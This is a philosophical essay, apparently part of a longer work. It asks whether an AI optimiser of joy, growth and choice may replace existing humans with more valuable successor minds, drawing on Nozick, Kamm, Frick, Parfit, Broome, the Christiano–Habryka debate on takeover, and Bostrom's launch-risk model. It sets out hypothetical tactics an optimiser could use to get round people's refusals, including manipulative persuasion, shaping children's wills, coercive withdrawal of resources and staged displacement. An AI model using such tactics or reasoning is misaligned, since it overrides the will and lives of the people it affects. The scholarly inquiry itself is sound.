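Even if overriding a refusal is much worse than losing a year of free living, a fixed penalty for it can protect the humans only for a time, because the optimiser overrides each refusal once while the successors go on choosing every year. Overriding a refusal would have to be more than 99 times as bad as losing a year of free living before a heavier weight on choice helped the humans at all. If it is 100 times as bad, the successors' total for choice in the first year falls to zero, and the humans keep their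 land that year if c is greater than 59.4a + 39.6b. After ten years, the successors' total is 9,000 (10,000 less the original penalty of 1,000), against the humans' 100.

Goertzel's disincentive does exist, and it matters most when the successors are only slightly better. If ten new minds with joy 7 and growth 5 replaced the ten humans, and all the weights were 1, they would score 2 a year more than the humans. Overriding the refusals subtracts 10, so replacement would take five years to make up the loss, and an agent that looked only four years ahead would leave the humans alone. Even if the agent helped the humans instead, and made them ten times as happy with ten times as much growth, they would score 60a + 40b + 10c, still far below the thousand successors.

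Goertzel's rule settles conflicts between wills by joy and growth, which gives a refusal even less weight. The comparison is then 600a + 400b against 6a + 4b, with no term for choice. Under this rule, a refusal protects someone only as long as nobody else wants anything incompatible with it.

### Promoting choice and honouring it

The calculations above count overriding a refusal as a small loss of the free choice the optimiser is trying to produce. People who refuse rarely see it that way. A woman who declines to donate a kidney doesn't expect the surgeon to weigh her refusal against the years of free choice the kidney would give someone else.

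The philosopher Philip Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, uses two pacifists to illustrate the difference between promoting a value and honouring it. A pacifist who promotes non-violence will fight a war that would end all wars. One who honours non-violence won't fight, even if refusing leads to more violence. The two often act alike. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War and disagreed only over the Second.

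An agent that honours choice leaves the ten humans where they are because they refused, however highly the successors score. It can still build successors elsewhere. Strictly speaking, it is no longer an optimiser, since it sometimes doesn't choose the available outcome that its values rank highest.

A promoter might also adopt a policy of respecting refusals. Pettit points out that people who promote a value need not calculate at every decision, and may do better by following a routine, such as generally respecting the rights that others can claim. But the humans' protection would then depend on the routine producing more value than breaking it would, and an agent has less need of the routine the more accurately it can calculate.

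Goertzel's essay does not settle whether valuing choice includes honouring it. His principle, "Maximize happiness, growth and choice", is an instruction to promote choice. Yet he also promises that humans' choices "will still be respected and figured into the equation". An agent can't always do both, because respecting a refusal means not letting the equation decide whether to override it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* similarly argues that theories which list unviolated rights among the goods to maximise remain consequentialist, because an action is still right only if it maximises those goods.

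Christine Korsgaard argues that values are intersubjective and rest on relations between persons. If so, choice matters because people can make claims on one another, and an optimiser that evicts ten humans to create more choice in the world has misunderstood why choice matters. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, thinks it somewhat misleading to speak of the value of humanity and prefers to speak of its status. On this view, even a complete list of values would leave out the status that the ten humans are relying on.

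Philosophers also dispute whether promotion is the only proper response to a value. Under a test Pettit proposed, responding to a value in a given way must amount to the same thing as responding in that way to the response itself. Appreciation fails, since appreciating choice differs from appreciating the appreciation of choice. McAleer (2008) argues that promotion fails as well. One can imagine someone promoting the promotion of choice by recruiting many incompetent campaigners, who then leave everybody with less choice. If McAleer is right, this test gives Pettit no reason to prefer promotion.

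None of this shows that everyone who values choice must honour it. In the premise test, honouring choice is an extra premise, something like "do not override a being's refusal about its own life, even to produce more choice". This premise doesn't mention species, so it would also protect machines from humans if the positions were reversed. It contradicts Promotion but is compatible with ranking outcomes by joy, growth and choice. A cosmopolitan could keep that ranking and stop treating it as a complete guide to action.

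Pettit argues that someone who calls an action right has a reason to prefer that it happen. So if it is right for every agent to respect refusals, an agent that accepts this has a reason to prefer that all agents do so, and it may sometimes secure more respect for refusals by overriding a few itself. To avoid this conclusion, the agent has to hold that "right" refers to something different for each agent, much as "prudent" does, which Pettit considers a drawback. He compares such agents to patriots from different countries, who can understand one another's loyalty without sharing it.

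An agent that honours choice differs from a patriot, though the comparison ought to make a cosmopolitan uncomfortable. Patriots favour their own countries, while the agent treats only its own conduct as special. It favours nobody's good over anybody else's, and respects a machine's refusal exactly as it respects a human's.

### The paradox of constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick based his theory of rights on limits of this kind, which he called side constraints. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* illustrates them with a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten people by executing one innocent person. If the sheriff treats rights as a goal, he tries to minimize violations and so may have to carry out the execution. If rights are side constraints, he must not execute the innocent person, even to prevent the riot.

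Nozick's reason was that persons are separate. Someone may sensibly put up with a dentist's drill now to avoid toothache later, because the same person has the pain and gets the benefit. When ten humans lose their lives and a thousand successors gain theirs, the humans who die get none of the benefit. According to Essential Scholars (2022), the constraints protect the capacity to form a plan of life and act on it, since Nozick thought that only a being with this capacity could have or strive for a meaningful life. Essential Scholars refers to "distinct individual human beings", but a successor with plans has the same capacity and would get the same protection.

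*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* may draw too strong a conclusion from the separateness of persons. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Separateness does seem to show that the successors' gains don't compensate the ten humans, but it doesn't follow that no gain, however large, could justify the loss. Nozick left open whether an agent might violate a constraint to prevent a moral catastrophe. The case of the ten humans probably doesn't depend on the answer, because failing to create a thousand happy minds is hardly a moral catastrophe.

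Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, raised the harder problem of how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act when its only morally relevant effect is to reduce the number of such acts. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes a simple case in which an agent who violates one person would prevent two other agents from each violating someone. Scheffler argues that anyone who finds these violations morally objectionable must prefer, from a moral point of view, that none occur. And in ordinary life, people who want a goal achieved choose the option that achieves it better.

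An agent that honours people's choices could easily face a case in which doing so leads to more deaths. For example, two rival AIs might each be about to kill the ten people of a different village, and the agent might be able to stop them only by seizing the power station that keeps ten people in a third village alive. If the agent honours the third village's refusal to give up the station, it lets twenty people die when it could have saved them by killing ten.

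The case of the humans on the farmland is simpler, because replacing them prevents no other violation. An agent that aimed above all to minimize overridden refusals would leave them alone, since that overrides no refusals instead of ten. But such an agent would not reliably protect humans in the long run. If humans murder about 400,000 people a year and the agent cannot stop them by gentler means, killing all eight billion today leads to fewer killings overall, provided the species would otherwise have lasted more than 20,000 years. A side constraint against killing rules this out, however long the species would have lasted.

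The philosopher Philippa Foot tried to remove the paradox. She thought that in moral contexts the phrase "a better state of affairs" gets its meaning from the virtue of benevolence, and has no clear meaning where justice forbids the act that would bring about that state of affairs. If so, those who refuse to kill one person to save five are not choosing a worse outcome. Scheffler replies that people torn between somebody's rights and the general welfare understand perfectly well the idea that violating those rights would have better results. He adds that one can state the paradox just by counting violations, without mentioning states of affairs.

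Scheffler left open two ways to defend the constraints. Their defenders might show that constraints serve some maximising purpose, though he could not see how to make a convincing case for this. Or they might show that maximising is only part of being rational, but he thought this would take more than pointing out that constraints feel natural.

### Inviolability as a status

The best-known reply comes from Frances Kamm, who developed a suggestion of Nozick's. *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference* (Burri 2016) explains it with the case of a killer who ties five people to a track and sends a trolley towards them. A bystander can save them only by pushing a massive man into its path. If the purpose of rights were to minimize killings, the bystander ought to push. On Kamm's view, rights mainly express a status, *inviolability*. A being is more inviolable the fewer the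 circumstances in which others may harm it without its consent.

If the killer murders the five, he wrongs them, but it remains true that he should not have killed them. If morality permitted the push, everyone would have a lower status, including the five people the push saved. In a 1992 article quoted in *Discerning subordination and inviolability*, Kamm writes, "It is the permission, not any actual violation of persons, that makes this so." The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks having the higher status is worth a good deal of danger. In a passage that appears in Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he says he would accept a significantly greater likelihood of being murdered to keep his right not to be murdered.

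This also matters to the successors, because a better design could displace them in turn. They would have the lower status even if no better design came along.

*Discerning subordination and inviolability* objects that Kamm comes close to defining persons as beings protected from consequentialism, when consequentialists deny that persons have this protection. She needs an independent account of what inviolability is. Burri finds one in the work of Warren Quinn. Quinn argued that a person's body and mind are parts of him, so it is fitting that he have the primary say over what others do to them. A morality that let others kill him whenever it was collectively best would treat him as a cell in a larger whole.

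Binder (2015), in *The Coptown Case*, denies that inviolability gives people more dignity than having their welfare counted in the utilitarian sum. The optimiser could say much the same to the ten humans, since it gave their joy the same weight as everyone else's. They could answer that it never asked them, which seems fair but will mainly persuade people who already agree with Quinn. Nagel's preference has a similar weakness, because the fact that people badly want a status is not in itself evidence that they have it.

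Kamm does not think persons are completely inviolable. They are sentient as well as rational, so what happens to them matters too, and in some conflicts welfare may outweigh the right to refuse. The cases that support her view also differ from replacement in a way that could count against the humans, because some people find it less objectionable to remove someone who is in the way than to use someone as a tool. The bystander needs the massive man's body to stop the trolley, whereas the optimiser has no use for the ten humans and would do just as well if the land were empty.

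Burri also answers an objection from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who suggests that personal sovereignty includes both rights and the power to enforce them. If others may push the massive man, the five people on the track have more ways of enforcing their right to life, which may make people more sovereign overall. Burri accepts that sovereignty includes enforcement, but not enforcement at the expense of innocent third parties. The ten humans threaten nobody, so on her view even a successor that had sovereignty would have no right to their land if taking it would kill them.

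### Giving choice strict priority

Goertzel's Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism puts choice first, and joy and growth count only when wills conflict. If it instead required producing as much choice as possible before considering anything else, the successors would win by 990 to 10.

Valuing choice protects the ten humans only if the optimiser doesn't count as a mind with a will of its own. The thousand successors don't exist yet, so they have no wills that could conflict with the humans' refusal. But the optimiser exists and wants the land. If it counts as a mind with its own will, there is a conflict. Joy and growth then decide it, and the humans lose.

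Even if a scrupulous optimiser didn't count its own wishes, it could build a single successor in unused space and give it a strong desire to live on the farmland with 999 others. It could also look for humans who want the Transcension to go ahead, such as Goertzel. An optimiser can nearly always find or create someone whose will conflicts with a refusal.

Protecting those who refuse requires a rule about whose choice decides what. If Quinn is right that each person has the primary say over his own body and mind, the optimiser's wish to replace the ten concerns something that belongs to them, so we don't need to appeal to joy and growth to decide between that wish and their refusal. This rule honours choice within a boundary. A later section discusses which boundaries a strong agent would have reason to accept.

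If inviolability covers only people's bodies, an optimiser could respect it by never touching the ten humans and still take all the farmland, rivers and sunlight around them. Nozick would have objected, because he thought that people's property rights constrain others too. Nagel, as the Mises Institute reports, holds that property rights are not natural. Anyone who takes the inviolability reply from Nagel therefore has to add that people have a claim to the means of staying alive before it protects them from an agent that only wants their land.

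### What counts as consent

If refusing protects people, they lose that protection when they agree, so an agent that respects refusals but wants the land has a strong motive to get them to agree.

It might appeal to *hypothetical consent*, the agreement people would give if they knew more or thought more clearly. Goertzel's reading of "Find rules that will be accepted" is close to this idea. He notes that minds often accept rules that are bad for them by their own standards, out of ignorance or self-delusion, so he asks for a community whose knowledge, intelligence and self-awareness keep increasing. That would help protect people from bad bargains, but the optimiser could tell the ten humans that they refuse only because they are ignorant, and that wiser versions of them would agree to go.

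The optimiser might be right that the humans who refuse to leave would agree if they were wiser, but this is only a prediction about them. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would agree, because they can't ask her. Once she wakes up and says no, her refusal replaces the assumption. It is also unclear what "wiser" means. Goertzel considered defining humaneness as what humans would wish to be if they were wiser, but objected that this first requires an ethical standard beyond what humans are or wish to be. If the optimiser supplies joy and growth as that standard, the wise humans will more or less by definition be those who agree to leave.

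Goertzel would rather persuade people than deceive or override them. He hopes that "a systematic process of education" will bring the majority to see that the rewards are worth the risks, and he is encouraged that people have nearly always embraced new technologies in the end. But if the education is meant to continue until people agree, their agreement shows little about what they want.

Persuasion does not usually invalidate consent. Someone who changes her mind after hearing an argument has still decided for herself, provided she could check the argument and was free to keep refusing. But an optimiser might be able to work out which sentence would persuade each listener, whether or not it was true. Its success would then be no evidence that the listeners understood and endorsed the plan.

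A patient optimiser could also leave the adults alone and use the schools to shape what their children want. If the children of the ten humans grow up wanting to be replaced by something better, nobody has overridden a refusal. A cosmopolitan who wants to forbid this needs a further rule about how people's wills may be formed. That rule will be difficult to write, because human parents shape what their children want all the time.

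The optimiser can also get agreement by making refusal worse. Suppose it dams the river above the farmland, then offers the ten humans a comfortable retirement somewhere else, and they accept. Most people would call this coercion, because the humans were entitled to the river. Now suppose that for a century the optimiser has given them medicine they cannot make themselves, and it announces that it will stop unless they leave. If the medicine was a gift, the optimiser is ending a gift, but if the optimiser encouraged them to depend on it, this looks more like a threat. Distinguishing the two requires an account of what the humans were owed, which valuing choice does not provide.

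The optimiser could instead make a generous offer that the ten humans can refuse without losing their present life, such as a million good years each in a simulated world if they vacate the land. They may find this almost impossible to turn down, but its appeal alone doesn't make it coercive. If all ten accept and clearly understand what they are doing, their choices no longer give anyone a reason to keep humans on the land.

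Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia can neither accept nor refuse. Burri considers it wrong to violate newborns even though they cannot defend themselves, and holds that an inviolable being is sovereign only if someone able to defend it may at least sometimes do so. So a guardian has to refuse on their behalf. But a guardian is supposed to act in the child's interests, and courts sometimes overrule parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child.

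If the optimiser offered to turn the children into something much happier than a human being, by a process they would survive, parents would have a weak case for refusing out of loyalty to humanity. The adults could stay human until they died, but no humans would come after them. An offer to end the children's lives and create happier children instead would be different, because it wouldn't benefit the existing children. People not yet conceived can't refuse anything either, so an optimiser that pays ten adults to have no children overrides nobody's choice.

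Consent is even harder to apply when people have to share the result. Suppose nine of the ten humans agree to go and one refuses. If the land can be divided, the optimiser can leave her a tenth of it and still realise about ninety times the value that the ten humans did. But some projects, such as taking the planet apart, can't be divided. If everyone has a veto over whatever affects them, she can stop such a project for as long as she lives, but if a majority decides, her refusal doesn't protect her.

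Goertzel tends to side with the majority. His Singularity Steward waits for the vast majority of humans, and he writes that once most people accept the risks, "democracy is satisfied". Even if it is, a vote decides without everybody's consent. A universal veto isn't neutral either, because it favours the existing arrangement. Someone's only hope of escaping death may be a technology that her neighbours have vetoed, yet she never consented to that arrangement. Valuing choice gives her neighbours a reason to refuse the technology for themselves, but it doesn't explain why their refusal should also decide the matter for her.

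### When a species chooses to end

Goertzel also considered a species that consents to its own extinction. He took the idea from Nietzsche, who thought that most people die badly because they don't know when and how to die, and that a mature mind would choose its time and die well. Goertzel imagined humanity recognising that it had "brilliantly and dangerously obsoleted itself" and ending gracefully, which he called the "Tao of Speciecide". He argued that if a species wants to annihilate itself because it feels that something better could use its mass and energy, it is perfectly compassionate to let it.

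He said he was being intentionally outrageous and wanted to offset what he saw as too much emphasis on preserving humans. He also saw a certain "quixotic nobility" in keeping humanity going against the universe's general tendency for the old to give way to the new.

A species has no will of its own, and Goertzel does not say how many of its members have to want extinction. If the majority decides for everyone, the dissenters die against their will, and the extinction is no more voluntary for them than replacement by an optimiser. If each member decides only for herself, nobody overrides anyone else's choice, but extinction then requires practically everyone to choose it. A single community that refuses and goes on having children can keep humanity in existence after everyone else has gone. Individual refusals can therefore protect the species as a by-product, and may do so for a very long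 time.

Ending a species is also irreversible, so people who consent to it should be able to change their minds until the last moment, as patients normally can until surgery begins. Nozick, however, accepted that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. On that view, a person could give up her right to refuse later, and the optimiser could hold her to a promise to leave that she made fifty years earlier. It could not hold her children to that promise, because they had not agreed to it.

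An agent that honours choice has to respect the refusal of any being that understands what it is refusing. This protects a machine that has plans for the future as much as it protects a human, and it protects the successors as soon as they can refuse their own replacement. Humans who cannot refuse depend on guardians, and unborn generations depend on people who are willing to have children. The protection lasts only until its holder dies or freely agrees to go, so the optimiser can wait until then to replace them.

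## Whether beings who already exist have stronger claims than possible ones

A newborn baby cannot refuse to be killed, but killing it still takes away the life it would have had. If nobody builds a successor, no being exists to lose anything. This difference does not depend on what anyone wants or can say, and it gives defenders of humans a reason to reject the premise that the goods of possible beings count as much as those of existing beings.

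Suppose again that the ten humans on the farmland and the thousand successors would each have welfare 1 a year. If the optimiser replaces the humans, total welfare rises from 10 to 1,000 a year, but ten individuals lose all the years they had left and so have a complaint. If it leaves the humans where they are, no successor has a complaint, because the successors never exist.

This reply relies on the *person-affecting view*, that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. The view protects the ten only when combined with a second claim, that existing cannot be better for a being than never existing. The usual argument for the second claim is that if existing were better for Ana than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Ana for anything to be worse for.

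*It's Good To Create Happy People*, an online essay against the view, replies that "better off" is ambiguous. If it means better off than one would otherwise have been, creating a happy person doesn't make her better off, but the essay holds that creating her can still be good, so the person-affecting principle is false. If it has a looser sense, in which someone who gets to live and love is better off for it, then existence can benefit people, and the second claim is false. The looser sense has some appeal because many people are glad to be alive, but all of them exist, and their gladness doesn't show that anyone is deprived when a possible person is never created.

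### Making people happy and making happy people

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argued that even classical utilitarianism does not require anyone to create happy people. He took its principle to be that everyone should be as happy as possible, which is logically equivalent to "if a person exists, he should be as happy as possible". An agent can fully comply with this principle without creating anyone. Decades later, Narveson described his main point as the difference between making people happy and making happy people.

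This is doubtful as history, since Sidgwick wanted a larger population for the sake of more total happiness. Narveson's principle is better read as a rival to Sidgwick's. By his principle, each of the ten humans on the farmland should be as happy as possible because they already exist. An optimiser that ends their lives fails all ten, but it does not fail a possible successor by not building it.

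The principle also changes what the optimiser may count. Under it, joy matters because it is good for whoever feels it, and growth matters only where it is good for somebody. Joyous Growth, which adds up happiness and new patterns across the cosmos, contradicts this view. Cosmopolitans who start with beings and then ask what is good for them can accept the principle. It doesn't mention humans, and it would protect machines already living in a place from human settlers.

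In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a person-affecting view partly because the alternative, total utilitarianism, could require everyone now alive to make enormous sacrifices so that the far future contains 10^40 happy people rather than 10^20. Pummer accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, but denies that any of it comes from the happiness of people who might never exist.

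### Happy lives and miserable ones

Suppose the thousand successors would live in unbroken agony. If existence and non-existence cannot be compared, they would not have been better off if nobody had created them. A simple person-affecting view therefore implies that there is nothing wrong with creating them. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, reverses Narveson's slogan to describe this position as being against making people miserable but having nothing against making miserable people, which hardly anyone would accept.

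Most people who like the original slogan therefore hold the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable, but not good, or at least not required, to create someone whose life will be happy. The asymmetry protects the ten humans and also forbids creating the thousand tormented successors. But it is hard to explain why misery should count against creating someone if happiness does not count in favour.

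One explanation appeals to interests. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Confused about making people happy vs making happy people* notes that a frustrated interest exists in the world where it goes unmet, so ethics has to take account of it there. If nobody in a world has an interest in some good thing, no interest goes unmet when that thing is missing. The comment adds that this reasoning goes much further than most people want. Like Singer's comparison of new preferences with debts, it counts frustrated interests against creating someone but never counts satisfied ones in favour. Since every life contains some frustration, the reasoning implies that the successors should not exist, but also that the ten humans should not have children.

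The philosopher Johann Frick offered a different explanation in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), starting from promises. People have a reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make promises just so that there will be more kept promises in the world. Their reason is to ensure that *if* they make a promise, they keep it, and they can satisfy it either by making a promise and keeping it or by not promising at all. They violate it only by making a promise and breaking it, so they have a reason not to make promises they can't keep.

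Frick thinks that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on those people existing. Creating a happy successor or creating nobody is consistent with these reasons, but creating a miserable successor violates them. The asymmetry between creating happy and miserable beings therefore follows without any special rule about misery.

For the ten humans the condition already holds, so the optimiser has reasons to make their lives go well, much as someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it. It has no reason of this kind to build the thousand. The philosopher Gregory Kavka had earlier used promising to make a point about scarcity that closely fits the farmland case. Someone who has made one promise and can keep only one should not make another. Likewise, people should not add to the population if that would leave them unable to do as well by those who already exist. But Kavka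 also thought that creating extra happy people has value, which weakens his comparison, because making extra promises has no similar value. Frick's version is more consistent because he denies that the happiness a person would have gives any reason to create them.

An optimiser will object that happiness is not like a kept promise, because keeping promises is useful to people who rely on one another, whereas joy is worth having for its own sake, and more of it is better. Frick replies that this treats well-being as something to be promoted and people as the places where it occurs. He thinks well-being matters because people do. The disagreement is deep, and counting every being's good in the same way does not settle it, since an agent who does so may care about goods and want beings to exist because they have them, or may care about beings and want goods for their sake.

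In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer argued against the person-affecting view, which he has also defended. He found no successful defence of the asymmetry, and concluded that people have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives across the galaxy as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. If he is right, the lives of the thousand successors count in favour of building them, and protecting the ten humans needs some other justification.

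### Choosing who will exist

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known objection to person-affecting views, the *non-identity problem*. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now, and because she is so young she gives it a bad start in life, so its welfare will be 5. If she waited ten years, she would have a different child, from a different egg, with welfare 8. Most people think she has a reason to wait. But the child she has now is not made worse off, because it would not otherwise have existed, and the child she would have had later never exists to be harmed.

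An optimiser would face such choices all the time. Suppose it has to fill an empty moon with one of two groups of a thousand minds, using the same resources for either. The groups have different members and different designs. Minds in the first group would each have welfare 0.3 a year, and minds in the second would each have welfare 1. Even Narveson's principle gives no reason to prefer the second group, because the members of the first are as happy as *they* could be. A cosmopolitan who has no preference between the groups has protected the ten humans by ceasing to care how well future beings live.

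Parfit considered widening the principle so that coming into existence can benefit someone. The wider principle correctly favors the happier group on the moon, because they benefit more. But the successors on the farmland also benefit from being alive. A thousand of them gain 1 each a year and ten humans lose 1 each a year, so anyone who adds up benefits under the wider principle must hand over the land.

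Frick designed his account to handle the non-identity problem as well. On this account, an agent that is going to create somebody has a reason to choose the being who will fare better, even though it had no reason to create anybody. That verdict seems right, but it requires comparing how well different people would fare, which Narveson's conditional leaves out. Critics can ask why this comparison matters if neither group would have a complaint.

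A defender of the ten can also point out that the girl and the optimiser on the moon choose only among people who don't exist yet, while ten of the people involved on the farmland already do. One can hold that possible beings count equally against one another but less than existing ones. If an existing being's welfare counts k times as much as a possible being's, the ten humans score 10k against the successors' 1,000, and they keep their land only if k is above 100. With ten thousand successors, k would have to be above 1,000. An optimiser that can keep adding successors can eventually outweigh any fixed multiple, so the humans need a priority that no number of successors can outweigh.

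Parfit thought existing people's claims had no extra weight, at least when the same number of people would exist either way. He compared two medical programmes. The first tests women during pregnancy and treats a condition that would otherwise disable a thousand children a year. The second tests women before they conceive and asks those with a different disorder to wait two months, so that a thousand healthy children are born instead of a thousand other children with the same disability. Only the children treated in the first programme are better off than they would have been, yet Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile. Someone who agrees, but gives existing beings stronger claims in other cases, must explain the difference. She might answer that the second programme kills nobody, and that a being with a life under way has more at stake than one whose life is about to begin.

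### Whether adding someone can be neutral

Narveson's slogan suggests that adding a happy person leaves the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome was drawn to this intuition, and argued in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that it does not hold together. His argument needs only three outcomes:

- the ten humans alone
- the ten humans and Eve, whose welfare is 5
- the ten humans and Eve, whose welfare is 8

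If adding Eve at welfare level 5 is neutral, the world with her is exactly as good as the world without her. If adding her at level 8 is also neutral, the world is equally good whether she lives at 5 or at 8. But the same people exist in both cases, and the second is better for Eve and worse for nobody, so it must be better. At most one level of welfare can therefore be neutral, and adding anyone above that level improves the world. If the successors are above it, the optimiser can again add up the value of creating them.

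Defenders of the intuition usually reply that "neutral" need not mean "equally good". Perhaps a world with Eve is neither better nor worse than a world without her, nor exactly as good. The two outcomes that include Eve can then both be unranked against the one that doesn't, while the outcome with 8 is still better than the one with 5.

Broome answered that neutrality of this kind can swallow up real harms. His reasoning applies directly to replacement. Take three outcomes, with welfare counted from now on:

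| Outcome | Each of ten humans | Each of a thousand successors |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 1 | never exist |
| Crowding | 1 | 0.1 |
| Replacement | 0 (killed now) | 1 |

Crowding only adds beings with mildly good lives to Humans alone, so on the revised intuition the two are unranked. Crowding and Replacement contain the same 1,010 beings, but Replacement has the larger total, 1,000 against 110, so it is better. If Humans alone were better than Replacement, it would also be better than Crowding, which it is not. Replacement is therefore not worse than Humans alone. The revised intuition implies that killing ten people and creating a thousand beings is not bad overall, even though the killing is bad and the creation is supposed to be neutral.

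The argument compares Crowding with Replacement by their totals. Someone who thinks the successors' gains cannot compensate for killing ten people will reject this comparison, but her objection then depends on a constraint against killing as well as the claims of existing beings.

Even if Broome's argument succeeds, it leaves the two outcomes unranked and does not show that replacement is better. An optimiser with these values would have no instruction about what to do with the farmland. A clause protecting humans could supply one without contradicting the optimiser's other values, but it would be an addition to them.

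Frick has defended a more radical reply, that how good an outcome is can depend on what else is available. If the only options are to create Eve at 5 or not to create her, creating her is acceptable. If Eve at 8 is also possible, creating her at 5 becomes wrong, though creating nobody is still fine. People often reason this way about children, and doing so removes the contradiction. But it leaves no single ranking of outcomes from best to worst, so an agent that reasons this way cannot be an optimiser in the strict sense.

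### When the agent makes the choice

The group of beings who already exist grows every day. If only existing beings have claims, a child conceived the night before somebody switches the optimiser on has a claim, but a child the same parents would have conceived the night after does not. A one-night difference looks like a poor reason for treating the two so differently, and philosophers have tried several ways to decide who has a claim.

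The simplest version counts only those alive at the moment of choice, so it gives no reason not to bury poison that will leak in two hundred years. The version that the Center for Reducing Suffering describes counts everyone whose existence does not depend on the choice, whether they live now or in a million years. This includes the poison's future victims, provided they would be born whether or not it was buried. It also includes the ten humans, who exist whether or not the optimiser goes ahead, but not their unborn grandchildren, whose existence depends on what the optimiser does.

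Another version counts everyone who ever actually exists. The optimiser then cannot know whether it ought to build the successors until it has acted. If it builds them, a thousand actual beings have gained, so the total favours having built them. If it does not, they never actually exist, so their possible gains do not count and the total favours having left them unbuilt.

A patient optimiser could also get round the protection by creating the successors before displacing the humans. It could first build the thousand successors in a cramped orbital station, where each has a welfare of 0.1 a year, without harming anyone. Once they exist, they would gain a total of 900 a year by moving to the farmland, while the ten humans would lose a total of 10. An agent that adds up the welfare of everyone alive at the time would find each step acceptable, even though the two steps together replace the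 humans.

The obvious reply is to judge the whole plan at the start, when it is worse for ten existing people and better for nobody else with a claim. An agent that foresees the second step should therefore refuse the first, or bind itself never to take the second. This stops the scheme, but it does not help if somebody else has already built the station, perhaps without thinking about the farmland.

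### Whether reflection would keep the preference

Humans give some priority to creatures that happen to exist, and a powerful agent might do the same. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed about this in 2023 in comments on a LessWrong post by Nate Soares. Soares had argued that artificial minds will not acquire inclusive values unless somebody instils them.

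Christiano agreed that an AI would not automatically have inclusive values, but thought Soares and others were too confident that it would care so little about humans as to use them for raw material. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He drew on how humans treat weaker animals, arguing that people like having cows around but also care, very slightly, that the actual cows get what the cows want. He used "kindness" to mean this respect for the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. He guessed that humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to it, and saw no good reason to be sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth.

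Habryka doubted that this attitude would survive much reflection. He argued that an agent that thought harder about the purpose of its kindness, and removed any bias towards the status quo, might give almost all its consideration to minds that could exist. He thought he would probably end up giving no special consideration himself to "systems that happened to have been alive in 2022", compared with possible ones that seemed more worth caring about. Similarly, an AI that cared about something human-like might be kind to an idealised human whom actual people would barely recognise.

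Christiano asked whether Habryka meant that humans, after long thought, would want to destroy existing agents and replace them with better ones. Habryka said no, and claimed that ideas such as "existing", "weak" and "preference" would break down in unpredictable ways as an agent understood the world better. He compared the worry to that of someone from an earlier age who complained that future people would do nothing for the gods in the sky. Modern people neglect the gods because they no longer think in those terms, rather than out of harshness. Christiano still thought the result Habryka expected was close to utilitarianism, because it meant treating existing and uncreated beings impartially and being willing to set nothing aside for those who exist. He did not believe that humans would lose 99 per cent of their kindness to existing agents if they had enough time to think.

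Christiano and Habryka each rely on an assumption the other rejects. Christiano assumes that ordinary concern for existing creatures is a fairly stable part of what people value, and that a mind formed by a different process could easily share some of it. Habryka assumes that the concern rests on concepts too crude to survive closer examination. Neither has much evidence about how minds change over long reflection. Most of their exchange is also about what agents will come to value, which leaves open what they *should* value. Even if reflective agents lost interest in existing beings, someone who accepts Frick's argument could say they were mistaken.

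Soares argued that even if Christiano is right, some of the many ways to satisfy a weak creature's preferences would ruin it. A powerful agent might grant people's wishes one at a time until they became something they would never have agreed to become. Christiano replied that someone trying to help a creature will normally try something else if the creature plainly hates the help.

The form of an agent's kindness matters as much as its strength. If the optimiser gives existing beings a small bonus in its sum, so that each human counts as 1.01, the ten humans total 10.1 against 1,000 and still lose everything. Christiano measured kindness by the share of resources an agent would spend on it. An agent that sets aside even a billionth of a galaxy for existing weak beings could let humanity keep the solar system. To do so, it needs either a value that a small amount of resources largely satisfies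 or a separate budget for those beings, and the optimiser of joy and growth has neither.

### Gambling with existing lives

Giving priority to existing people protects them from being sacrificed for possible people, but not from risks taken for their own benefit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking to build a superintelligent AI that might cure ageing, if only the interests of people now alive counted.

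His simplest model compares launching such an AI immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30), rounded down for simplicity. With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone would have the yearly risk of death of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent. At that constant rate people would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

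(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would fall to a third.

An agent who favours existing people must still decide which of them to favour, because they differ in what they have to lose. By the same formula, someone with eight years left could accept a risk of 99.4 per cent, and someone with sixty years left a risk of 95.7 per cent. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

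Waiting may be better than launching at once, because safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the initial risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which that risk declines. The best time to launch is then

t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, this gives a wait of just under nine years, when the risk is still about 32 per cent. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but more people would die during the extra delay than the added safety would be expected to save.

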